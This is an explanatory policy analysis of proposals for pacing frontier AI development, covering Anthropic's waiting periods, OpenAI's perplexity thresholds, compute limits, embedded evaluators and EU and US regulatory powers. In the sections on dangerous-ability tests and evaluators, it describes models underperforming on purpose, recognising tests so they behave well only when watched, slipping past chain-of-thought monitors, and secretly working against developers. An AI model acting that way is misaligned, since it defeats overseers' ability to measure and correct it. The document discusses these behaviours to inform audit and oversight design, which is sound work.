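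The legal minimum would be longer, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a qualified agency could extend it substantially. It would apply to frontier models with "significantly greater capabilities" and give people time to study what a new model can do and how it behaves before it starts to influence the design of the next one. The new model would stay out of capabilities research by default, so the wait would begin even without any sign of danger, and a safety team would not have to persuade anyone to stop.

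### An illustration of the effect

The effect of a wait depends on how long development takes. Suppose each generation of models takes *D* days to develop, the developer must then wait *W* days, and work on the next generation cannot start until the wait is over. The developer can produce 365/(*D* + *W*) generations a year. The figures below use two invented development times.

| Wait | Generations a year if development takes 120 days | Generations a year if development takes 30 days |
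|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 12 |
| 14 days | 2.7 | 8 |
| 60 days | 2.0 | 4 |
| 90 days | 1.7 | 3 |

A 60-day wait cuts the number of model generations by a third if each takes 120 days to develop, and by two-thirds if each takes 30 days. The rule therefore slows a developer little while progress is slow, and most when AI has made development very fast. Even if development took no time, a 90-day wait would allow only about four generations a year (365/90), while a 14-day wait would allow 26. The 14-day trial is useful practice, but alone it would be a weak limit in the situation that worries Amodei most.

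These results depend on waiting and development not overlapping. In practice they would overlap, because staff could use the previous model to help prepare the next one during the wait. If they made 30 days' worth of progress during a 60-day wait, the wait would delay the next model by only 30 days. A developer might also put more improvement into each generation, or release a series of upgrades that were each too small to count as "significantly greater". Whoever writes the rule would have to decide how to add up small upgrades.

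Lifland's group included some of this in a more detailed forecast. It assumed that a wait of 60 to 90 days took effect in January 2027 and applied to every incremental improvement, which he calls generous. In the forecast, this wait delayed the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. With a 14-day wait throughout, the delays were about two weeks and four weeks. These are medians of very wide ranges, from a model whose basic assumptions many researchers dispute, but they suggest that even a short wait, applied repeatedly, achieves more than a single six-week delay to pretraining. Lifland likes the idea and wants a longer wait, together with limits on the computing power that companies may use for AI research.

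A wait that only American companies observed would also reduce their lead over China, which Amodei puts at no more than six to twelve months in most cases. In the 120-day example, a 90-day wait would cut the rate of progress to 57% of what it was (120/210). If Chinese developers continued at the old American rate, they would make up a six-month lead in 14 months and a twelve-month lead in 28. This calculation probably overstates the danger, since developers who are behind learn partly by copying the leader and would have less to copy. Amodei argues that the lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions and that tighter export controls can protect it.

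### What outsiders can check

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* asks how anyone outside Anthropic would know that pretraining had been delayed. Outsiders had not seen the original November date and will not see the run begin, so Anthropic is the only source for both. It also decides when its security is good enough. Tech Trenches concedes that a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, and so believes that the company did move something. The legal risk is a good reason to accept that there was a delay, but not its exact length.

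Some readers had suspected since September that the calls for caution were marketing for the stock-market listing. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the November essay, so investors evidently did not see the delay as a serious loss. But the rise is poor evidence that marketing was the motive, because the index provider MSCI was adding the stock to its global indexes that day, which requires some funds to buy it.

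The 14-day wait is harder to check than the delay. Safety work is exempt and Anthropic decides what counts as safety work, so an inspector would need to know what a model was being used for as well as whether it was in use. Even a company acting in good faith could find the boundary unclear. During the delay, for example, Anthropic has been improving its RL environments and pretraining data to improve alignment, but cleaner data could also make the next model more capable. Removing the exemption would be worse, because safety researchers could not use a new model to help them study it during the wait. It would be better for Anthropic to log each use of a new model during the wait, with its stated purpose, and let its embedded evaluators review the doubtful cases.

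### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when an industry shapes the rules meant to restrain it so that they serve its own interests. David Sacks, the Trump adviser who defended the order against Fable 5, had accused Anthropic of pursuing it as early as October 2025. Freedom Bunker reports that Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, repeated the accusation after the November essay. He argues that only companies with large legal teams can afford to comply with rules of this kind, so the leading developers would write them and then shut out newcomers. He also objects that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but doesn't discuss how to align the officials who could switch it off.

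Anthropic's lobbying gives the charge some support. A draft bill the company had shared with Congress leaked in the autumn. thezvi reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that the draft would have overridden a significant amount of state law. One critic, Nathan Calvin, said it also seemed to set an enormously high bar for the federal government to block a company's systems. This is hard to reconcile with Amodei's November essay, in which he wants federal law to be a minimum and the government to have the power to block systems. Either he changed his position within weeks, or the company privately asked for less than he had publicly supported.

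In his reply to Calvin, Amodei listed decisions that had lost Anthropic money or political goodwill, including the delay to Mythos, its support for California's SB 53 and its refusal to sell to companies based in China. The waiting period also fits the charge poorly, because it would most hurt the company with the best model, which could not use its main advantage for two or three months. If the law compared each new model with the best existing one, a company that was catching up would not have to wait. Risk assessments and licensed tests, by contrast, would burden a newcomer more, because they cost large and small developers about the same. Legislators could reduce that problem by applying the law only above a high level of computing power or capability, which would exempt most start-ups but not a well-funded newcomer at the frontier.

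Le Pogam's point about officials is the stronger part of his argument. In June one department took a model offline without publishing its evidence, and no court ruled on whether it had the authority to do so. A regulator that could also block training would have more power over the industry than that department did, so the procedure Amodei mentions only briefly would need to be central to the law.

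### The charge that the plan is too weak

thezvi supports most of the principles and doubts that they would restrain a company that wanted to evade them. A developer could write a risk assessment that satisfied the law and revealed little. He notes that Anthropic already has two documents, its own scaling policy and a separate framework that it wrote to comply with SB 53. The major developers also test their models before release already, so a duty to test changes little unless a bad result has consequences. Even embedded evaluators, he reports, have not received the full access of an employee, because companies want to protect their intellectual property.

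Amodei would presumably reply that the government's power to block a model provides the consequences. That is true only if the government is willing to use this power against a company whose products millions of people rely on, and if the evidence reaches the government in time.

A waiting period would also conflict with Anthropic's commercial plans. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi concludes from the October prospectus that the company's core business plan is "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this. He also concludes that, apart from admitting evaluators, Anthropic would slow down only if the whole industry did. The 14-day trial is a small exception, and Anthropic can end it at any time. A legally required 90-day wait would interfere with the plan far more, giving Anthropic's investors a reason to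 oppose the law that its chief executive has proposed.

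## Shared capability thresholds and the perplexity proposal

Under a shared capability threshold, developers agree in advance on a level of capability that none of them will exceed until it can show that specified safeguards exist. Below that level, they compete as before. A waiting period, by contrast, delays every new frontier model by the same number of days, however dangerous the model is. The if-then commitments that companies wrote from 2023 onwards used a rule similar to the shared threshold, but each company chose its own thresholds and could revise them. With a single threshold for everyone, a careful developer does not fall behind by stopping there, provided that its rivals stop too.

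OpenAI proposed such a threshold in two essays in November 2026. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the first on 22 November. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published the second on 30 November, a few hours after Amodei published his five principles for a law.

### OpenAI's two essays

Pachocki worries that AI will soon speed up research on pretraining itself. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he describes giving OpenAI's models unsolved mathematics problems for more than a year. When the company moved to a stronger model, important results suddenly began arriving one after another. He thinks something similar could happen in pretraining research as soon as 2027, because researchers there have also missed simple ideas for years. He expects AI to help with alignment and monitoring as well, but probably not fast enough to keep up. The comparison with mathematics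 is imperfect, as he partly admits, because pretraining research relies more on experiments, which take time and computing power.

He therefore wants an industry standard that sets a first limit on development and specifies what developers must achieve before they go beyond it. His example of such a requirement is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which are AI systems that check a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct. These monitors help only while the written reasoning reflects what the model is doing. Pachocki also wants developers to agree, by the time anyone first uses the next generation of models, on how to evaluate them and how to look for flaws in their safety cases.

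Altman and Brockman turned this into two general principles in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. The first limits how much smarter than people superintelligence may become, though the limit can rise as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. The second requires developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass each threshold. The test for the first threshold should be monitorability, meaning how well people can follow what a model is doing and why, because OpenAI has found its models harder to monitor as they become more capable.

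Pachocki's limit would lift once monitoring caught up. In the second essay, Altman and Brockman go further, arguing that even a perfectly aligned system could be beyond human control if it were far beyond human understanding. If so, better alignment alone would not be enough to lift the limit. In a post reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman expects monitorability and alignment to limit progress at first. He also thinks society will soon have to decide how much smarter than people AI should become, a question that laboratory tests cannot settle.

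### What perplexity measures

OpenAI wants to define the thresholds mainly by perplexity, used alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and before each token it gives a probability to every possible continuation. If the passage has *N* tokens, and *pᵢ* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came in position *i*, then:

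perplexity = exp( −(1/*N*) × Σ ln *pᵢ* )

Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 to the three tokens in a passage.

1. The negative natural logarithms are 0.693, 1.386 and 2.079.
2. Their average is 4.159/3 = 1.386.
3. The perplexity is exp(1.386) = 4.

On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens. A model that predicted every token with certainty would have a perplexity of 1.

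OpenAI publishes the logarithm of perplexity, which is the average in the second step. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, OpenAI measures this on a fixed snapshot of its own code that it keeps out of the training data. OpenAI does not state the base of the logarithm, so the right-hand column below assumes natural logarithms.

| Log-perplexity | What Pachocki associates with it | Perplexity |
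|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 | GPT-3.5: fluent conversation | 2.69 |
| About 0.91 | GPT-4: useful step-by-step reasoning | 2.48 |
| About 0.76 | A later model: major results in mathematics | 2.14 |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | No model yet: new abilities he cannot predict | 1.97 to 2.01 |

The differences look small because much of any text is easy to predict. A model learns spelling, grammar and common phrases early, and the errors that remain are mostly in places that need knowledge or reasoning. For example, a model can better predict the next line of a program if it has worked out what the program does. Pachocki argues that pretraining creates a model's underlying abilities in this way, and that later methods such as RL mostly draw them out.

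He also argues that perplexity will remain informative for longer than ordinary benchmarks. The benchmarks that researchers used for GPT-2 and GPT-3 were nearly useless by the time of GPT-4, which almost reached the top score. But researchers can still compare models by how well they predict text.

However, a score does not show what a model can do. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI development, observed that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which score. thezvi accepts that the mathematics results came with a lower score but doubts that this proves one caused the other, since so much else about the models was improving at the same time (thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). Developers therefore could not claim that a particular danger begins at 0.70, and a perplexity limit would be a precaution against unknown abilities.

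### The faults of the measure

Scores from different companies are hard to compare, partly because each company divides text into tokens in its own way. In the example above, the model gave the whole passage a probability of 0.5 × 0.25 × 0.125 = 1/64. Suppose another model gave the passage the same probability but divided it into six tokens instead of three. Its perplexity would be 64^(1/6) = 2 instead of 4, although it predicted the text no better. OpenAI's series may contain this error, since GPT-4o divides text differently from GPT-4, and thezvi reports a concern that the graph does not correct for the difference.

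Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, suggests reporting bits per byte instead, which divides the model's total error by the length of the text in bytes. In the example, both models need log₂ 64 = 6 bits for the passage, so if it is 12 bytes long, both score 0.5. Microsoft has also published a log-perplexity that is directly comparable with OpenAI's. Its MAI-2 Base scored 0.819 on OpenAI's test text, close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. Suleyman calls this a special case, because Microsoft divides text the same way OpenAI does and had access to OpenAI's test data.

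A more serious fault is that perplexity misses gains from later training and step-by-step reasoning. thezvi reads the graph as showing that OpenAI's base models, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, hardly improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Over the same period OpenAI introduced reasoning models, which were far more capable. If developers had agreed in 2023 not to go below GPT-4's perplexity, most of that progress could still have happened. Pretraining has improved quickly again since GPT-5.3, so a limit would slow developers more now than in 2023, but they could still put more effort into RL.

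Pachocki also admits that nobody knows how low the score can go. Part of any text is unpredictable, so the score has a floor, and as models approach it, smaller reductions will mean larger gains in ability. If the floor were a log-perplexity of 0.60, going from 0.80 to 0.70 would remove half of the avoidable error, and going from 0.70 to 0.65 would remove half of what was left. Evenly spaced thresholds would therefore allow larger and larger jumps in capability.

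InfoCom reports that outsiders cannot check OpenAI's figures because they were measured on the company's private code. Publishing the code would not solve this, because developers could then train on it and lower their scores without making their models more capable. An auditor could instead keep a secret collection of text and test every company's base model on it. Even so, Google DeepMind researchers have objected that a low score does not prove that a model is accurate, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

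### Training compute as a yardstick

Legislators have so far relied on training compute, the total number of operations a developer uses to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP). California's SB 53 sets its threshold for frontier models at 10²⁶ FLOP, the same number used in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked. Developers who cross these thresholds take on duties such as assessing or reporting risks, but they are not required to stop.

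A developer can estimate training compute before training starts. A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter (one of the numbers that make up the model) per token of training data. A model with 500 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens would need about 6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³) = 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the EU's threshold and below California's. Chips and electricity use also provide physical evidence, so an inspector doesn't have to rely only on what the company reports.

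As algorithms improve, developers can train more capable models without crossing a fixed compute threshold. If the computing power needed to reach a given capability falls to a third each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years and 3.7 × 10²⁴ in three, below even the EU's threshold. For this reason a METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, speaking personally, considers perplexity a much better basis for pacing than compute alone. Developers can also get more capability under a threshold by training a smaller model on a larger one's answers, or by letting a model reason for longer when it is in use, which does not count as training.

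### Tests of dangerous abilities

Tests of dangerous abilities are the most direct measure of what people fear, such as a model breaking into a computer system or helping someone make a biological weapon. But the results come only after the developer has built at least an early version of the model. The tests also cover only the dangers somebody thought to test for, and Pachocki warns that nobody may be testing for the next important ability.

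A developer can lower the results by testing with poor tools, or by training a model to do badly on purpose. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that auditors check for the second by briefly training the model on the tested tasks, which should bring out any ability it was hiding. It also suggests having AI systems search the company's research for training meant to lower the model's scores.

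Models may also change their behaviour during tests without any instruction from the company. A model's ability to recognise a test is called evaluation awareness. Tests often differ from real work in ways a capable model can detect, such as unusually tidy files or an obvious temptation to cheat. If training has rewarded good behaviour in similar situations, the model may behave well in tests and differently in real work.

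Recognising tests can make a model look safer as it becomes more capable. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of real tasks but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises half of all tests, testers see misbehaviour in 5% of them. If its successor recognises 99%, they see it in 0.1%, although the successor still misbehaves in 10% of real tasks. Pachocki expects models with log-perplexities of 0.68 to 0.70 to be better at recognising when they are being evaluated and when they are being trained, and expects today's methods of auditing alignment to become less reliable.

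A model has less opportunity to distort its perplexity score, because testers calculate it from the probabilities a base model gives to existing text, before later training shapes how the model acts. But OpenAI's plan also needs a test of monitorability. Testers would probably have to see whether monitors catch a model misbehaving, and a model that recognises the test may not misbehave. Perplexity might therefore be a reliable signal for developers to stop, while the evidence for letting them continue remained much weaker.

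| Yardstick | What it measures | When the reading arrives | How a developer can game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | How well a base model predicts text | Throughout pretraining | Choose training data that keeps the score high; seek gains from RL and reasoning instead |
| Training compute | Operations used in training | Before training, as an estimate | Use better algorithms; train on a larger model's answers |
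| Tests of dangerous abilities | Success at chosen tasks, such as hacking | Once a working model exists | Test with poor tools; train the model to underperform |

Developers could combine these. Planned compute could be used to decide which training runs an auditor should watch, perplexity could show how a run was progressing, and tests could check for specific dangers before anyone used the model. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, Amodei prefers capability thresholds to compute limits and wants a qualified agency to set the thresholds. He has not proposed any values for them.

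### Two designs for pacing in one country

The AI Futures Project, Lifland's forecasting group, published its plan about a week after the July statement by AI employees. It assumes that the US government enforces the rules, with outside auditors working inside the companies. It has four options, from the simplest to the most ambitious:

1. A temporary pause. Companies stop improving frontier models, including those they use only internally. The government could enforce this by requiring them to spend all their computing power on serving outside customers.
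2. Minimum shares of computing power. Companies spend, for example, at least 70% on outside customers and 25% on safety research that they publish. That leaves 5% for making models more capable.
3. Older models for research. Companies may use AI in AI research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier.
4. A cap on risk. Independent assessors estimate the danger from each company's work, and the company must keep it below a set level.

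The government would normally choose either the minimum shares or the nine-month rule, not both. It would also measure the capabilities of the companies' models, including internal ones, and adjust the shares if progress was too fast. The group suggests using the Epoch Capabilities Index or a similar score that combines many benchmarks, plus some private tests that companies cannot prepare for.

As with Anthropic's 14-day wait, safety research is hard to separate from capability research, so the plan requires companies to publish the code and results of their safety work. A company that labels capability research as safety work would then be funding research that benefits its rivals. However, companies may keep their best methods out of safety experiments, which would make the experiments less relevant to the models they sell. The group would therefore start with a share of about 5% and allow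 some redactions.

The share for outside customers has its own loophole, since a company could pay a customer to generate training data and then buy it back. The group would ban companies from buying AI-generated data and from training on their customers' data.

The nine-month rule resembles Amodei's proposed waiting period of 60 to 90 days but is at least three times as long. The public would probably get a new model before its developer could use it for AI research, which would reduce the advantage a company gains from keeping its best model to itself. Like the waiting period, the rule slows development most when progress is fastest. Fixed shares of computing power, by contrast, provide most of their extra time while models are still relatively weak, and the group thinks time is more valuable later.

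It considers the cap on risk the best option in principle and the easiest to do badly. Its illustrative cap is an average risk of irreversible AI takeover of about 1% per company per month, which the group admits is enormously high. US aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. A monthly cap also does not limit the total risk. If three companies each ran an independent 1% risk every month, the combined risk would reach about 40% after 17 months (1 − 0.99⁵¹) and 64% after 34. A longer slowdown would therefore need a lower monthly cap. Assessors would also have to estimate the probability of something that has never happened, while companies pressed them for low estimates and a hostile government might press for high ones. Shares of computing power are cruder, but they apply equally to every company, and auditors can count them.

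The group estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States stopped, so a purely domestic plan can gain at most about a year. When the group published the plan, its members disagreed about whether to begin aggressive pacing immediately. They agreed that it should begin by the time companies would rather fire all their human programmers than give up AI. Their median forecasts for that point were between 2027 and 2030. By December, Lifland was arguing for a pause as soon as possible.

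Fist and Khan, of the think tank Institute for Progress, propose a narrower design. The government would first identify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. It would then give companies incentives to move staff and computing power from that work to other uses. These include improving control of AI systems, repairing widely used software, and developing scientific tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins.

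They aim to slow the riskiest research without slowing innovation in general. They fear that unprepared politicians will respond to a crisis with a much blunter measure, such as the proposed ban on AI data centres, which would also hold back medicine and the rest of the economy. They also expect specific thresholds to make compromise easier. Someone who doubts that AI will ever automate its own development can accept a limit that applies only if it does, because they expect the limit never to take effect.

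Fist and Khan do not say where the thresholds should be, and they leave open whether to define risky research by its speed or by the abilities it produces. They want the government to prepare now, for example by requiring more transparency about automated research and developing ways to verify what companies do. Another of their seven goals is to extend the American lead in AI. One reader objected that this seems to require more of the work Fist and Khan want to slow. Tighter export controls could extend the lead without faster research at home, but relying on faster research instead would undermine the rest of the plan.

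### What OpenAI has not specified

Altman calls his proposal "a high-level idea" and accepts that its details will matter a lot. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) lists three missing details: where the first limit lies, who checks that developers respect it, and what happens if a developer exceeds it.

Pachocki's forecast of new abilities between 0.68 and 0.70 makes 0.70 an obvious candidate for the first threshold, though he does not propose it. A threshold of 0.70 would be only 0.06 below the score at which the mathematics results began, a smaller step than the one from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. Any shared threshold would put the leader at the greatest commercial disadvantage, because the first company to reach it would have to wait while others caught up. Microsoft, at 0.819, would have much further to go than the leader before reaching 0.70.

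OpenAI also has not defined the condition for going further. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) cites a Reuters report that Pachocki did not specify the safety milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it. A usable condition might require monitors to catch a stated share of deliberately planted misconduct, with a maximum rate of false alarms. Altman and Brockman concede that applying any standard will take some judgement, so it matters who decides. If each developer decides for itself, one that is eager to continue can declare its own monitoring good enough.

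Sharing the measurements may also take time. Amodei welcomed perplexity as a step towards a common measure, according to Diario TI, but Anthropic had not published its own scores. thezvi thinks securities law may be part of the reason, because after its stock-market listing Anthropic was in a restricted period until 14 December, and investors could later challenge any number it released.

OpenAI gives governments no specific role in enforcing the limits, whereas Amodei wants a law. Altman hopes to advance the idea through the White House accord, a voluntary agreement that leading developers signed in September. Without a penalty, a developer that crossed the threshold secretly would gain a lead, and one that crossed it openly would lose little except its reputation. The others would have to choose between staying within the limit and crossing it too. OpenAI has not proposed a rule for that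 choice.

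## Audits, embedded evaluators and regulators' legal powers to stop a model

A shared limit on capability works only if someone outside the company can tell when a model has reached it. Regulators with the legal power to stop a model also need this information, and the developer holds nearly all the evidence. A voluntary pause does little to reassure rivals if they have only the company's word that work has stopped.

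Outside reviewers have sometimes interpreted the evidence differently from a developer. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) supports Anthropic's view that the models it had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR also read a private version of the August risk report and concluded that the public version "overall understates" how much development was speeding up, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

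Anthropic had published a similar report six months earlier. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that that report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about the use of its models, and METR thought the survey's size and framing made it weak evidence. A regulator who had seen only the public reports would have had less reason to act than METR did.

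### Whom the companies admitted

An ordinary outside tester receives a model, often shortly before release, and reports how it performs. The embedded evaluators whom Amodei and Altman promised to admit in September 2026 were to have nearly the same access as employees, so they could also read incident records, question engineers and follow a model through training.

Anthropic brought in six METR researchers in October. They have company laptops, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Only METR has this level of access. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, has the narrower assignment of reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August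 risk report, and it needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic plans a middle tier for evaluators who would see more than SecureBio does and could publish without approval.

Anthropic also chose Faculty, the AI business of the consulting company Accenture, and pays for its work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Accenture and Anthropic have run a joint business group since December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that nobody with other significant business at a laboratory should assess it. Anthropic's criteria, published in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), rule out evaluators who own shares in the company or depend on it financially. Accenture is too large to depend on Anthropic for its income, but it has a commercial relationship to protect. METR takes donations and accepts no payment from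 developers, but they give it free use of their models, which it needs for its research.

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out what each will do:

- Apollo Research has a team of six for four months. It will assess whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developers, and whether the safeguards would detect it.
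- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest RL run so far, including failures that the company's tests and monitors missed.
- Transluce has six weeks to examine the quality of the alignment tests that OpenAI runs after training.
- Goodfire will study the internal workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

thezvi is glad of all four but does not think they keep Altman's promise. The projects are short, the evaluators cannot read the company's internal chat, and OpenAI limits whom they may talk to. No one has the job of checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. METR had asked to investigate internal incidents, and OpenAI acknowledges that the agreed scope is narrower than METR's proposal. Mikita Balesni, a safety researcher who had recently left OpenAI, recalls watching outside auditors bargain for small improvements in access and asking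 his colleagues, "Why are we having these conversations at all?"

OpenAI calls this a first phase and says its procedures must balance access against security and confidentiality. The agreements may well improve OpenAI's safety work, but they would do less to confirm a pause. METR could probably tell that the one run it is studying had stopped, but not whether the company had started another. To check that, an evaluator would need records of how OpenAI uses all its computing power.

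### What evaluators may publish

The best evidence of how dangerous a model is may also show competitors how to build one. Before the October agreement, Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought extensive control over what evaluators could publish. Under the final terms, Anthropic can redact narrow categories of information but cannot veto METR's findings. METR may publicly dispute a redaction as long as it does not reveal the redacted information.

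METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) showed how much a company can withhold even when it allows publication. The assessment, which began before the embedded programme and drew on about 11 weeks of internal data, produced METR's estimate of how much Anthropic had sped up. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching them. METR published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know where the gaps are.

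Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up would give others a "roadmap" for going faster. This is a reasonable worry, and any attempt to publish the case for a pause raises it too. Withholding the details also benefits Anthropic commercially, as McCandlish acknowledged.

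OpenAI's terms for outside evaluators have improved since the summer. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to test OpenAI's monitoring system. Staff escorted them, and their OpenAI laptops never left the building. Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received 61 pages of findings, while the public got a broad summary that didn't indicate what the company had removed. Under Apollo's newer agreement, OpenAI may not remove a finding just because it is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how redactions weaken its conclusions. But Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it some other way.

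A government body could ease this conflict by receiving the unredacted report in confidence. Evaluators already handle secrets under strict rules. METR (2026), for example, says it sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, from public to internally siloed. But no official has both the right to see the full report and the power to act on it.

### Bank examiners

Anthropic likens its arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place permanent inspectors in the largest banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. The comparison is mostly useful for showing what the arrangement still lacks. US law entitles bank examiners to see a bank's records. The bank does not choose its examiners or negotiate the scope of their work, and it cannot end their access when it dislikes the results. Most of their findings go to the regulator in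 confidence, which avoids disputes over redactions.

Examiners also work for agencies that can give orders. A US banking regulator can issue a temporary cease-and-desist order if a practice threatens to cause serious damage before a full hearing can be held. The order takes effect as soon as the bank receives it, and the bank then has ten days to ask a federal court to set it aside. Anthropic had no comparable way to go to court when the Commerce Department cut off Fable 5. Embedded evaluators can't issue orders, so METR can warn Anthropic and publish its concerns, but it cannot stop a training run.

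Banks also get more examiners than the six-person team evaluating Anthropic. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects the team to spend most of its time keeping up with Anthropic's internal documents, and wants the number of evaluators to grow as the models become more capable.

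Even a large team with legal authority can find problems and fail to get them fixed. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, its supervisors had already found many of its weaknesses, but 31 of their warnings were unresolved. The Federal Reserve's own review concluded that the supervisors had not acted forcefully enough. An AI regulator would need good access and rules about when a finding must lead to action.

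### The European Union

The EU's AI Act contains the clearest existing power to take a general-purpose model off the market. The European Commission supervises such models through its AI Office and has had enforcement powers since 2 August 2026.

1. Under Article 91, the Commission can demand documents and information from a developer.
2. Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself, if the documents do not settle whether the developer complies, or to investigate a systemic risk. A warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists can prompt such an investigation. The Commission can appoint outside experts and request access to the model, including its source code.
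3. Under Article 93, the Commission can request that the developer comply with its duties, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

The third step is close to an order despite the word "request", because Article 101 allows a fine for ignoring it. The maximum is 3% of the company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €40 billion could be fined up to €1.2 billion.

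The Commission can request measures against a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". For withdrawal or recall, the only condition is that the step be necessary and appropriate, which leaves the Commission a lot of discretion. The developer has mainly procedural protections. It has a right to be heard, with exceptions for urgent cases, and it can challenge the decision in the EU's courts. The AI Office may also open a dialogue before any request, and if the developer offers adequate commitments, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. The US government also obtained commitments from Anthropic in June, but only after shutting down the product.

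The power does not extend to training, because the Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. The Commission could therefore withdraw a model from sale in Europe while its developer kept training a successor elsewhere. A voluntary code of practice fills part of the gap. Its signatories, which include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google but not Meta, agree to assess risks during development and normally to involve outside evaluators before release. The Commission and the developers have had little time to learn how the Act and the code work in a dispute.

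### State laws in the United States

American states have mostly required disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes large frontier developers publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also report critical safety incidents and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from their internal use of models. That last duty is unusual because it covers models that no customer has seen. SB 53 does not require an outside audit, but developers must describe in their frameworks how they use third parties to assess risk. The state can seek a fine for violations, but the law gives no official the power to halt a release or a training run.

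California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, came closer to creating a legal power to stop a model. Before training a model, developers would have had to build in the ability to shut it down completely. They would also have had to hire outside auditors every year, and the attorney general could have asked a court for an injunction.

The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 had a similar provision, which would have forbidden a developer to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that removed the ban and brought the Act close to California's law. From January 2027, large developers must publish their safety plans and report incidents within 72 hours. Fines go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The office that will oversee developers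 is part of the state's Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks, so it may be able to draw on colleagues with inspection experience.

Illinois passed SB 315 in 2026 with Anthropic's support. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei groups it with the California and New York laws as transparency legislation. He thinks such legislation was right for 2025 but is no longer enough.

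Two California bills introduced in 2025 deal with AI auditors. SB 813, as introduced, would have let state-approved private bodies certify AI models. Certification would have given the developer a defence if someone later sued over an injury, but it was voluntary, so a developer without it could still train and sell its model. The weakness of this design is that private bodies competing for customers have a reason to be lenient. AB 1405 would require AI auditors to enrol with the state and give the public a way to report their misconduct. It would not require developers to hire an auditor, but a law that did would need rules of this kind.

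### Federal measures

No federal statute lets an agency stop a frontier model because it is unsafe. President Trump's June 2026 executive order invites developers to share models before release but gives officials no power to block a release. In the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. That pledge may still have some legal force, because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive the public about their practices. The FTC has opened an inquiry into the industry.

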